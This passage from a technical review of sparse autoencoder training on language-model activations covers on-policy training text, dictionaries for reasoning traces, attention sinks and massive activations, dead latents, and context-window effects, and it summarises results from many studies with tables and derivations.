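If one continuation has a probability of 99% and another 1%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces the second to about 0.01%, so anything that depends on it becomes a hundred times rarer. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely continuations more common, but the text then becomes less like what the model would normally write, and that likeness was the reason for using the model's own text.

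### FaithfulSAE

Cho and colleagues removed the dependence on prompts by having each model generate text from only its beginning-of-sequence token. They generated between 100 and 180 million tokens per model, then trained TopK dictionaries of 12,288 to 18,432 latents, usually at a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model. They trained most dictionaries on 100 million tokens and those for the largest model on 150 million. For each combination of model and corpus, they trained two dictionaries with different random seeds. They matched the decoder directions one to one, with the usual threshold of 0.7.

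The first experiment used two Pythia base models. It compared each model's own samples with three instruction datasets, which should be unfamiliar to models without instruction tuning. It also included dictionaries trained for each model on text sampled from the other.

| Training text | Shared between seeds, Pythia 1.4B | Shared between seeds, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 71.5% | 29.1% |
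| The other Pythia model's samples | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The second row comes closest to a direct comparison of on-policy and off-policy text. Both models had the same pretraining corpus, and each gave slightly more stable dictionaries on its own samples. The 2.8B model gave less stable dictionaries on the smaller model's text, so simpler text was not enough to make the latents stable. But the experiment had only two seeds per cell, and the 1.4B model's advantage over Alpaca and Open-Instruct is too small to be meaningful. The instruction datasets may also differ from the samples in variety, and this design can't separate the effect of variety from that of unfamiliarity.

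Against web text, the method mostly lost on stability.

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

Cho and colleagues' explanation is that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned, and that their pretraining data included web text anyway. The models' own samples were less varied. Gemma's 121 million tokens contained 93% of its vocabulary, but its samples began with only about 1,000 different tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. Cho and colleagues suggest choosing the first token more evenly or raising the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries trained on the same corpus share so few latents that this measure is not very informative about any of the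 three.

They also tested how well the dictionaries preserve the model's computation by replacing activations with their reconstructions on five kinds of text. The Llama 3.1 8B dictionary trained on FineWeb raised the model's loss significantly more than the one trained on the model's own samples. But dictionaries trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on samples, and they were more stable.

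Next, they trained classifiers on the reconstructed activations to detect sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in Yelp reviews, and grammatical acceptability. The dictionaries trained on samples gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, but by less than a percentage point in 11 of them. The largest gap favored the dictionary trained on FineWeb, which gave 83.9% accuracy on film reviews with Gemma, compared with 77.3% for the one trained on samples.

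Cho and colleagues most emphasise that SAEs trained on the model's own text had a lower share of "fake features", their term for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in random token sequences. This held for five of the seven models, all but the two Pythia models. In Llama 3.1 8B the share was 0.42%, against 0.53% for the Pile and 0.55% for FineWeb, or about 68 latents out of 16,384 instead of 88 or 90. The test doesn't show that these latents are fake, since a latent that fires on gibberish may reflect a real response of the model to gibberish.

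They didn't examine whether individual latents were interpretable, and they didn't test chat or reasoning models, where on-policy text should matter most. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing remedies for unfamiliar text, including training on a model's own output, as heuristic.

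### Dictionaries trained on chains of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is a prominent open example, and its developers also trained smaller Llama and Qwen models to imitate its output. Most published work on traces uses these distilled models.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU dictionary with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of the distilled Llama 8B. They used a billion tokens, half from LMSYS-Chat-1M and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a set of DeepSeek-R1 traces on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The distilled model didn't write any of this text, but the traces come from the model it learned to imitate, so they are probably close to what it would write itself. The paper reports 84.2% explained variance at an L0 of 85, but the 2025 preprint reports 68.5% at an L0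 of 86 for the same training set-up, so neither figure is a safe basis for comparison with other dictionaries.

To find latents related to reasoning, they started from words. They compared how often each word appears in DeepSeek-R1's traces and in reference solutions to the same problems, removed words that are common in books, and chose ten that seemed to mark reasoning. Words of this kind include "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then gave each latent a score,

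$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{other}}} .$$

$\mu_i^{R}$ is the latent's average activation in a window from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{other}}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how evenly the latent's activation is spread over the ten words. $\alpha$ is set to 0.7. A latent that accounts for 0.5% of all activation near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.4% if it responds equally to all ten. If it responds equally to only two, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.12%.

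The researchers took the 200 highest-scoring latents, read the examples that activated each, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified latents while the model worked on benchmark problems, by adding twice each latent's maximum activation along its decoder direction. With one latent amplified, accuracy on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more correct answers. The best gain on MATH-500 was 2.2 percentage points, and amplifying another latent made the traces on that benchmark 20.5% longer.

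Some of the reported MATH-500 gain is probably a selection effect, because the team chose the latents for the full evaluation mainly by how much they helped on that benchmark. Of the 46 latents, 9 improved MATH-500 accuracy by at least half a point and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The latent with the largest AIME gain also made the traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so its effect can't come from longer reasoning.

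Other researchers train much smaller dictionaries on whole sentences or steps of a trace. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses 430,122 sentences that four R1-distilled models wrote in response to 12,102 exam questions. It averages the activations over each sentence and trains TopK dictionaries with only three active latents per sentence. The data is on-policy, since each dictionary is trained on traces from its own model. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) trains a dictionary of 2,048 latents for the distilled Qwen 1.5B on activations from 500 mathematics problems. The researchers chose a small width because they considered reasoning behaviours much less complex than language as a whole. They also had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or something else, to compare the dictionary with labels that didn't come from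 it.

Averaging over a sentence reduces the influence of any single word, but it loses information about where in the sentence a latent becomes active. With so few latents, these dictionaries can sort reasoning steps into broad types but can represent few rare concepts.

### Whether the latents appear without traces

Galichin and colleagues tested whether the latents come from the traces, the reasoning model, or both. They trained a dictionary on the Llama 3.1 8B base model with SlimPajama, then fine-tuned copies of it after changing the model, the text, or both. Each fine-tuning stage used 30% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. They counted a latent from the original reasoning dictionary as present in a new dictionary if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

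| Model at the final stage | Text at the final stage | Present, of the top 200 latents | Present, of the 46 verified latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SlimPajama | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | SlimPajama | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Traces | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning, after a stage on the base model with traces | Traces | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning, after a stage on the reasoning model with SlimPajama | Traces | 73% | 51% |

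A dictionary trained on the reasoning model without traces contained none of the verified latents, and the traces alone were not enough either. In the refusal experiment on Qwen, by contrast, a dictionary trained on the base model with chat text captured much of the refusal direction. Training a model to write long traces may change its activations more than ordinary chat training does, or Llama's pretraining data may have contained less text of the relevant kind.

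The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. All the target latents came from a dictionary trained on the reasoning model with traces, so any dictionary trained on something else should match it less well. A useful control would measure what share of that dictionary's ordinary latents also reappear at each stage. If those are nearly as scarce in the first three rows, the zeros are weak evidence about reasoning in particular. Variation between random seeds may explain some of the 40% to 49% of verified latents still missing from the last two rows. Galichin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to fine-tuning the dictionaries instead of training them from scratch, and they acknowledge that a rotated direction could fail the threshold even if the concept survived.

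### The objection that the latents track words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that many supposed reasoning latents respond to surface cues such as the word "wait". Their theoretical argument extends the earlier result that a latent is useless when its concept's strength is below $\lambda/2$. They model an activation from a reasoning trace as

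$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g ,$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for the cue and $g$ is the rest of the reasoning, spread at random over $k-1$ other perpendicular directions. The average squared length of $g$ is 1. Even if the dictionary has a latent for every direction, the share of the reasoning component's squared length that survives the $L_1$ penalty is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} .$$

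When $a = b = 10$, the cue and the rest are equally strong. With $\lambda = 2$, the cue's latent has an activation of 9. If the rest is spread over 900 directions, a typical coefficient is only 0.33, well below the cutoff of 1. Here $u = 3$, and at most 0.3% of the rest survives. The argument works only if reasoning has no stable direction of its own apart from the cue, and the theorem can't establish that.

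To test real dictionaries, they ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens, through each model and ranked latents by how strongly their peak activations separated the two groups. For each of the top 100 latents, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the Pile texts. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning corpus, between 45% and 90% of the latents showed at least a small but statistically significant rise in activation.

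Galichin and colleagues had trained one of the dictionaries on reasoning traces. Of its top 100 latents, 77 responded to inserted tokens when the reasoning texts were mathematical and 59 when they covered general subjects. The Gemma 3 dictionaries in the main comparison averaged 78 and 72. They come from Gemma Scope 2, whose chat versions were trained on ordinary conversations. Training on traces therefore didn't clearly produce latents that depend less on particular words, although the models also differ.

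Ma and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the latents that had not responded. Gemini proposed what each latent detected and wrote counterexamples. A counterexample could be text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half its previous maximum, or a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept its activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents tested qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

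That zero partly reflects a demanding standard. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a latent passed only if no change of wording affected it. Knowing how often latents for uncontroversial concepts fail the same test would help to interpret the zero. Ma and colleagues also selected latents differently from Galichin and colleagues, so their results don't directly assess the 46 verified latents. They accept that a latent might mix cues with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many latents.

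The two studies also got different results from amplifying latents. Ma and colleagues amplified three highly ranked latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and accuracy on AIME didn't improve. They argue that even a real gain would be weak evidence, because earlier work had raised scores on such benchmarks with simple changes to the words in the trace.

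The stage-by-stage experiment is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection. "However" and "perhaps" are common on the web, so a dictionary trained on web text should contain a plain detector for either word, but it contained none of the 46 verified latents. A latent could instead respond to such a word only when the model is in a state that reasoning training produced. This would fit both studies, since Ma and colleagues inserted their tokens while running the reasoning model. The word would still be part of what activates the latent, so a label such as "uncertainty" would overstate what the latent represents.

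### Prompts, replies or both

Published dictionaries have used prompts alone, replies alone and whole transcripts, but usually for different models and purposes.

| Work | Text trained on | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, smaller run | users' instructions only | no replies |
| *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, main run | instructions and replies | many chatbots |
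| Gemma Scope 2, chat versions | users' prompts with new replies | the model being studied |
| Cho and colleagues | unprompted samples | the model being studied |
| Galichin and colleagues | conversations and reasoning traces | many chatbots and DeepSeek-R1 |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | sentences from reasoning traces | the model being studied |

Instructions alone were enough for the refusal direction, but they can't cover behavior that occurs only while the model is answering, such as backtracking.

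Adding long replies to the training data makes concepts that occur in the prompt rarer, so a dictionary is less likely to learn them. The distilled Llama 8B wrote about 3,900 tokens per problem on MATH-500. With a 100-token prompt, the end of the prompt would occur once in 4,000 tokens instead of once in 100. If one prompt in 20 is a harmful request, the end of a harmful request occurs 50 times per 100,000 tokens in a corpus of prompts alone, but about 1.25 times in a corpus of full transcripts. The earlier threshold for a dictionary with 32,768 live latents, about 3 per 100,000, lies between the two. A dictionary trained on prompts alone would probably learn a latent for this position, and one trained on full transcripts probably wouldn't, even though its corpus contains the same requests.

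Researchers can avoid this by running the full transcript through the model, so that every activation has its real context, then drawing a fixed share of training vectors from the prompts and the rest from the replies. Drawing half from each would put the end of a harmful request at about 25 in 100,000 training vectors. Concepts in the replies would become about half as common as they were in full transcripts, which matters much less than a fortyfold drop.

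## Special tokens and positions with very large activations

In many language models, the first token and sometimes a few others have activation vectors many times longer than the rest. These high-norm tokens usually make up less than 1% of the training activations, but they can account for most of the squared error that a sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

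An attention head gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and these weights must sum to one. When none of these tokens is relevant, the head still has to put the weight somewhere, and in most trained models much of it goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they stop information from different tokens from mixing too much.

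Attention sinks tend to be the tokens that carry massive activations, which are single, very large entries of the activation vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an entry as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

| Model | Largest entry | Median entry | Ratio, approximately | Tokens with massive entries |
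|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 13,000 | first token, first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 3,000 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 24,000 | first token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" |

An SAE's loss depends on whole vectors, and the ratios between vector lengths are much smaller. If the ordinary entries in LLaMA2-7B's 4,096-entry vectors follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.2, a typical vector has a length of about 19. The first token's vector has a length of at least 2,622, which is more than 100 times longer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that about 0.8% of token vectors at layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B were more than 20 times as long as the median, or about one token in each 128-token context.

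The massive values barely depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set four of these values to zero, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their averages instead left perplexity at 5.47, so the model needs these values, but they work like constants.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention never brings it information from other positions. If every document begins with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the activation at that position is the same vector every time.

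Models differ in what triggers massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that the first position triggers them in Llama 2 and the BOS token does not, while the reverse is true in Mistral-7B. Without a BOS token, Mistral-7B's massive activations are on the first full stop. Putting a BOS token at the start moves them there, and inserting one after the full stop produces them on both tokens.

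### What a few long vectors do to the loss

Suppose a batch has 999 tokens with activations of length 10 and one with an activation of length 1,000. The squared lengths add up to 99,900 for the ordinary tokens and 1,000,000 for the long one, so the long one accounts for about 91% of the total. A dictionary that outputs zero has a squared-error loss equal to this total, so the first updates mostly go towards reconstructing one token. Later, an error of 1% of that token's length adds 100 to the loss, as much as outputting zero for an ordinary token.

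The same arithmetic inflates explained variance. If the dictionary reconstructs the token with the very large activation perfectly but leaves 30% of the ordinary tokens' variance unexplained, overall explained variance is still about 97%.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured this in the middle layers of ten models. The long vectors within a model point in nearly the same direction, so the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is that share and the dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, then

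$$\text{unexplained share outside PC1} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1 - w_1} .$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Someone who trained dictionaries on two corpora with different shares of tokens with very large activations could easily mistake this effect for a difference in quality.

The long vectors also make dictionaries less reproducible. Suppose the activation is $(c, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and activation $c$ reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with activation $c/1.6$, because their second entries cancel. With TopK, the loss is the same for both solutions as long as $k$ is large enough to allow the extra latent, so different random seeds can lead to different solutions. An $L_1$ penalty is lower for the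 single latent, since the pair's activations add up to $1.25c$.

In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents in a TopK dictionary reappeared when the seed changed, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. A latent's importance is how much the model's loss rises when the latent is set to zero. With a ReLU and $L_1$ dictionary, 95% to 100% of the top 50 reappeared. Comparing only the most important TopK latents across corpora could therefore show almost complete disagreement even if the corpus had no effect. Excluding latents that partly align with PC1 from the ranking fixes most of this problem without retraining.

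### Moving dictionaries between base and chat models

High-norm tokens were also the main exception to dictionary transfer in the 2024 experiments whose explanation Galichin and colleagues dispute. The researchers used the Pile to train dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 1 2B, then tested each dictionary on the other version of the same model. They set aside tokens whose activations exceeded a norm threshold, less than 1% of the total. On the remaining tokens, Mistral's base dictionary gave almost the same loss in the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary, though with more latents active. Qwen's results were similar. Gemma's dictionaries didn't transfer, and chat training had changed that model's weights unusually much.

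The swapped dictionaries reconstructed tokens with very long activation vectors so badly that they spoiled the average error. Replacing those activations with their reconstructions also caused errors that spread through the rest of the model. A likely reason is that a base dictionary learns the base model's exact values. If chat training moves a vector of length 1,000 by 5%, the resulting error of 50 is five times the length of an ordinary vector in the example above.

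The tokens set aside differed between the base and chat versions of Qwen. In the base model, all of them were BOS tokens. The chat model had more than three times as many, and 71% of them were other tokens within the first ten positions. A rule that drops only the BOS token would have worked for the base model but missed most of the long vectors in the chat model. In Mistral's base model, 63% of the tokens set aside were BOS tokens, and most of the others were first newlines.

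Training the Mistral base dictionary further on 5 million unfiltered chat-model activations made it about as good as a chat dictionary trained on 800 million, so fixing the failure didn't require a new dictionary.

### When the average activation is large

A different kind of outlier can stop latents from activating. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) studies entries of the activation vector that have roughly the same large value on every token. These entries shift all tokens by about the same amount, whereas a massive activation affects only a few tokens.

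At initialisation the biases are zero, so the input to latent $i$ is the product of its encoder row $w_i$ with the activation. With $\mu$ as the average activation, this splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu) .$$

The part with $\mu$ is the same for every token. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that entry adds 10 to the latent's input, so the latent fires on every token. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the latent never fires, and because it then gets no gradient of its own, it can't recover.

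Simon and colleagues measure the severity as $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. For randomly chosen encoder directions, the share of latents whose input is negative on all $N$ test tokens is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 1$ almost no latents are dead. At $\gamma = 15$ about 39% are, and the share approaches half as $\gamma$ grows. TopK makes it worse, because a latent must also beat most of the others on at least one token. With 8,192 latents and 64 active, the formula becomes $\Phi(2.42 - C/\gamma)$, which gives about 98% at $\gamma = 15$. That matches the share Simon and colleagues observed at initialisation for AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with about that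 value of $\gamma$.

The test of the prediction covered 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.82 for negative inputs and 0.89 for TopK. The formula overestimated this share when activations were heavy-tailed, because an unusually large fluctuation on one token can activate a latent that the formula predicts to be dead.

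The SAE's bias can learn to subtract $\mu$, but on synthetic data it learned far too slowly when $\gamma$ was large. When $\gamma$ was 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of $\mu$ within 200,000 updates. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, it had reached only 50% to 70% of $\mu$ after 2 million updates, and 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead. Large inputs amplify the effect of small changes to the encoder weights, so the latents that do fire learn to reconstruct the mean first and leave the bias little to correct.

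The remedies they compared on one layer of ESM3, a protein language model, gave clearly different results:

- With no remedy, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training.
- AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, lowered this to about 25%.
- Normalising each token with LayerNorm lowered it to about 20%, but the dictionary recovered fewer known biological concepts than with no remedy.
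- Centring, which starts the bias at the centre of the activations, kept it near zero.

A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. Centring wasn't enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Even with centring, about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, removed the problem at initialisation.

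This matters less for language models than you would expect from the headline figures. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries with no dead latents on every language model in their suite, and centring changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia. High-norm tokens also don't directly cause latents to die in this way, because lengthening a vector multiplies every latent's input by the same factor, so the same latents still have the largest inputs.

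However, high-norm tokens can spoil the centring. If 2% of tokens have length 1,000 and point the same way, they move the average by 20, twice the length of an ordinary vector in the earlier example. Something similar happened in 4 of 19 models. In ModernBERT-Large, a language model that encodes whole texts, centring on the average raised the share of dead latents at initialisation from 34.5% to 88.3%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens, lowered the share to zero.

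### Comparing the treatments

Dropping the first token is the simplest treatment, but whether it works depends on the model. For texts of up to 128 tokens, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removed different positions and recomputed the first principal component's share of the variance.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
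| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough for GPT-2 but does almost nothing for Qwen. It works for Llama only when the input includes the BOS token, because without it other positions also get large activations. Gemma's odd middle figure may come from padding. If the software pads short texts on the left, the first position holds padding and the BOS token comes later, so it is safer to remove the BOS token by its identity than by its index.

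Filtering activation vectors by length, as Ghosh and colleagues and the Qwen-Scope team did, doesn't require knowing which tokens have long vectors. The exact cutoff often doesn't matter. At layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length removed the same 0.8% of tokens. But at layer 30 the long vectors were only 10 to 20 times the median, so a cutoff of 20 removed nothing and PC1 still accounted for 75% of the variance. Anyone applying one cutoff to every layer should therefore check how many tokens it removes at each.

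Dividing all activations by a single number does not fix the problem of very long vectors, because the ratio between long and short vectors stays the same. Lieberum and colleagues scaled Gemma Scope's activations this way, which makes it easier to reuse settings across layers, but they avoided the problem by excluding certain tokens. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes scaling GPT-2's activations to a length of $\sqrt{768}$. Scaling each vector to that length would make them all equally long, but if the paper means the average length, the long vectors would stay longer than the rest.

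Normalising each vector amounts to reweighting the loss. If the dictionary reconstructs $x/\|x\|$ and multiplies the result by $\|x\|$, then

$$\left\| \frac{x}{\|x\|} - \frac{\hat{x}}{\|x\|} \right\|^2 = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2} .$$

In the batch of 1,000 tokens, the long token's share of the initial loss falls from 91% to 0.1%. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) centres each entry and then divides it by its standard deviation, which also shrinks the outliers. If an entry is huge on one token in 128 and near zero on the rest, its scaled value on that token is about 11, however large the original value was.

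*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared treatments directly and added one called bypass, which removes the PC1 part of each activation before training and adds it back to the reconstruction, so every token stays in the training set. The table shows averages over three seeds for TopK dictionaries with about 64 values per token. All five runs centre the activations first. The loss is the language model's cross-entropy when reconstructions replace the activations at every position, including those the filter removed from training. The error is the share of the activations outside PC1 that the reconstruction leaves unexplained, measured on tokens whose activations have ordinary length.

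| Treatment | Loss, GPT-2 | Loss, Qwen-2.5-7B | Error, GPT-2 | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 4.114 | 2.505 | 13.6% | 27.8% |
| Filter above 10 times the median | 5.320 | 2.866 | 13.4% | 34.3% |
| Normalise each token | 4.129 | 2.656 | not reported | not reported |
| Whitening | 4.136 | 2.465 | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| Bypass | 4.116 | 2.465 | 13.4% | 23.6% |

For GPT-2, removing the long tokens barely improved reconstruction of the other tokens, so in this case the 91% calculation overstates the lasting damage. This is probably because the long vectors are so similar that the dictionary soon learns them. For Qwen, filtering worsened reconstruction of ordinary tokens, while whitening and bypass helped substantially.

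The filtered dictionaries have high losses because they are run on tokens they never trained on. Anyone who filters during training should leave the original activations in place at those positions when running the model on reconstructions, and should say so when reporting the loss. Otherwise a dictionary trained with a filter will look much worse than one trained without it, even if both handle ordinary text equally well.

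Exclusion rules don't always stop PC1 from dominating. With start, end and padding tokens excluded, the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the unexplained share of total variance for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries tested. By the formula above, PC1 still held about half the variance. For the original Gemma Scope, the typical ratio was close to 1.

### What exclusion removes from chat data

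Special tokens are defined by their role in the text format, not by the length of their activation vectors. The BOS token is special and often has a long vector. The first full stop in a LLaMA2-7B input also has a long vector, but it is an ordinary token, and a control token in the middle of a conversation may have a vector of ordinary length. A rule based on token type therefore can't replace one based on vector length, or vice versa.

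The difference matters most for chat data. The refusal latents in Qwen fired on control tokens at the end of a harmful request, so dropping every special token would have removed the positions where those latents fire. The concept's frequency $p$ in the training data would then be zero, however many conversations the pipeline processed. Even dropping only start, end and padding tokens can cause this if the marker that closes a user's turn is also the model's end-of-sequence token.

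Removing a token usually loses more information when the text before it can vary. Nothing comes before the BOS token, so dropping it loses only one constant vector. Gemma Scope's chat-model dictionaries leave out the user prefix. In the first turn of a conversation with no system prompt, only fixed tokens come before that prefix, so its activations are constant too. Later in the conversation, the prefix follows real text, and its activations can depend on that text. The marker that opens the assistant's reply always follows the user's request, so its activations can depend on that request.

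A long vector can also contain information about the text in its ordinary entries. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks in vision-language models encode global information that affects the output, although this is weak evidence about text-only models. Even without a filter, a standard TopK dictionary would probably miss such information, because in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B it used about 63 of its 64 active latents on a massive-activation token to reconstruct PC1. Bypass frees those latents to reconstruct the rest of the vector.

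For a chat dictionary, the safest approach is to list the tokens whose vectors exceed the cutoff at each layer, separately for each control token and turn. Control tokens with vectors of ordinary length can stay in the training set. When a control token follows real text and has a long vector, bypass keeps its position available. Dropping the position makes sense only if the dictionary won't be used to study what the model represents there.

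## Context length and token position

Limiting how much text the language model reads at once removes many more positions from a dictionary's training data than excluding special tokens does. A dictionary trained on 128-token pieces of text never receives an activation from position 129 or later, so it has to extrapolate on longer text.

### How researchers set the window

A model processes text in windows, and the activation at each position depends only on that token and the earlier tokens in the same window. Some teams truncate each document, keeping only its first $L$ tokens. Others pack documents by joining them end to end, usually with a separator token between them, and cutting the result every $L$ tokens.

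| Dictionaries | Model | Training window |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | 64 tokens |
| Public residual-stream dictionaries from 2024 | GPT-2 small | 128 tokens of OpenWebText |
| Muhamed and colleagues, general dictionaries | Pythia-70M | first 128 tokens of random Pile documents |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | ten models | Wikipedia entries cut at 128 tokens |
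| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | documents cut at 1,024 tokens |

A 64-token window holds about 50 English words, so even the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 was trained only on activations from the first few sentences of a context.

Truncating and packing sample different parts of a document. Suppose documents average 800 tokens. Truncating them at 128 tokens discards 84% of the text, and every window starts at the beginning of a document, so titles and introductions are overrepresented. Packing keeps all the text, but only about 16% of the 128-token windows contain the start of a document. The others begin partway through one, and the model processes them without the preceding text. A packed window of 1,024 tokens contains 1.28 document starts on average, so the model often has an unrelated document earlier in its context.

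The stated window is also only an upper limit. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* raised the limit for GPT-2 from 128 to 512 tokens, the number of activations from its sample of Wikipedia text rose from 9,811 to just 12,831. Fewer than a quarter of the 12,831 came from beyond position 128, because most entries in the sample were short.

### What happens beyond the training window

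In an early test in 2024, two researchers ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in 1,024-token windows and recorded the L0 and squared error of the public dictionaries in the table at each position. Both were normal up to position 128 and then rose steeply. The language model's loss followed the same pattern when reconstructions replaced the activations. The dictionaries for layers 1 to 4 degraded most, while some for later layers still worked reasonably well up to about position 200. Activation vectors were slightly shorter at late positions than at early ones, so unusually long vectors can't explain the failure.

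The mismatch also changed which layers looked reliable. On LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, reconstructions at early layers barely reduced accuracy, and those at late layers reduced it more. The pattern reversed on the Children's Book Test, which puts 20 sentences of story before each question. GPT-2 small answers 41.9% of these questions correctly without reconstructions. Accuracy fell to about zero with reconstructions at early layers and to about two thirds of the original with those at late layers. The benchmarks use different kinds of text, so length may not account for the whole reversal.

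One explanation is specific to GPT-2, which has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. Training a dictionary on 128-token windows covers only 128 of these vectors. The researchers thought this accounted for most of the failure at layer 0, where the activation is the sum of the two vectors. They doubted that it explained the failure at later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is a small part of them. They also suggested that the encoder can't separate weak concepts from noise on unfamiliar activations, which would fit the rise in L0. They didn't test either explanation, and hoped that longer training windows would fix the problem.

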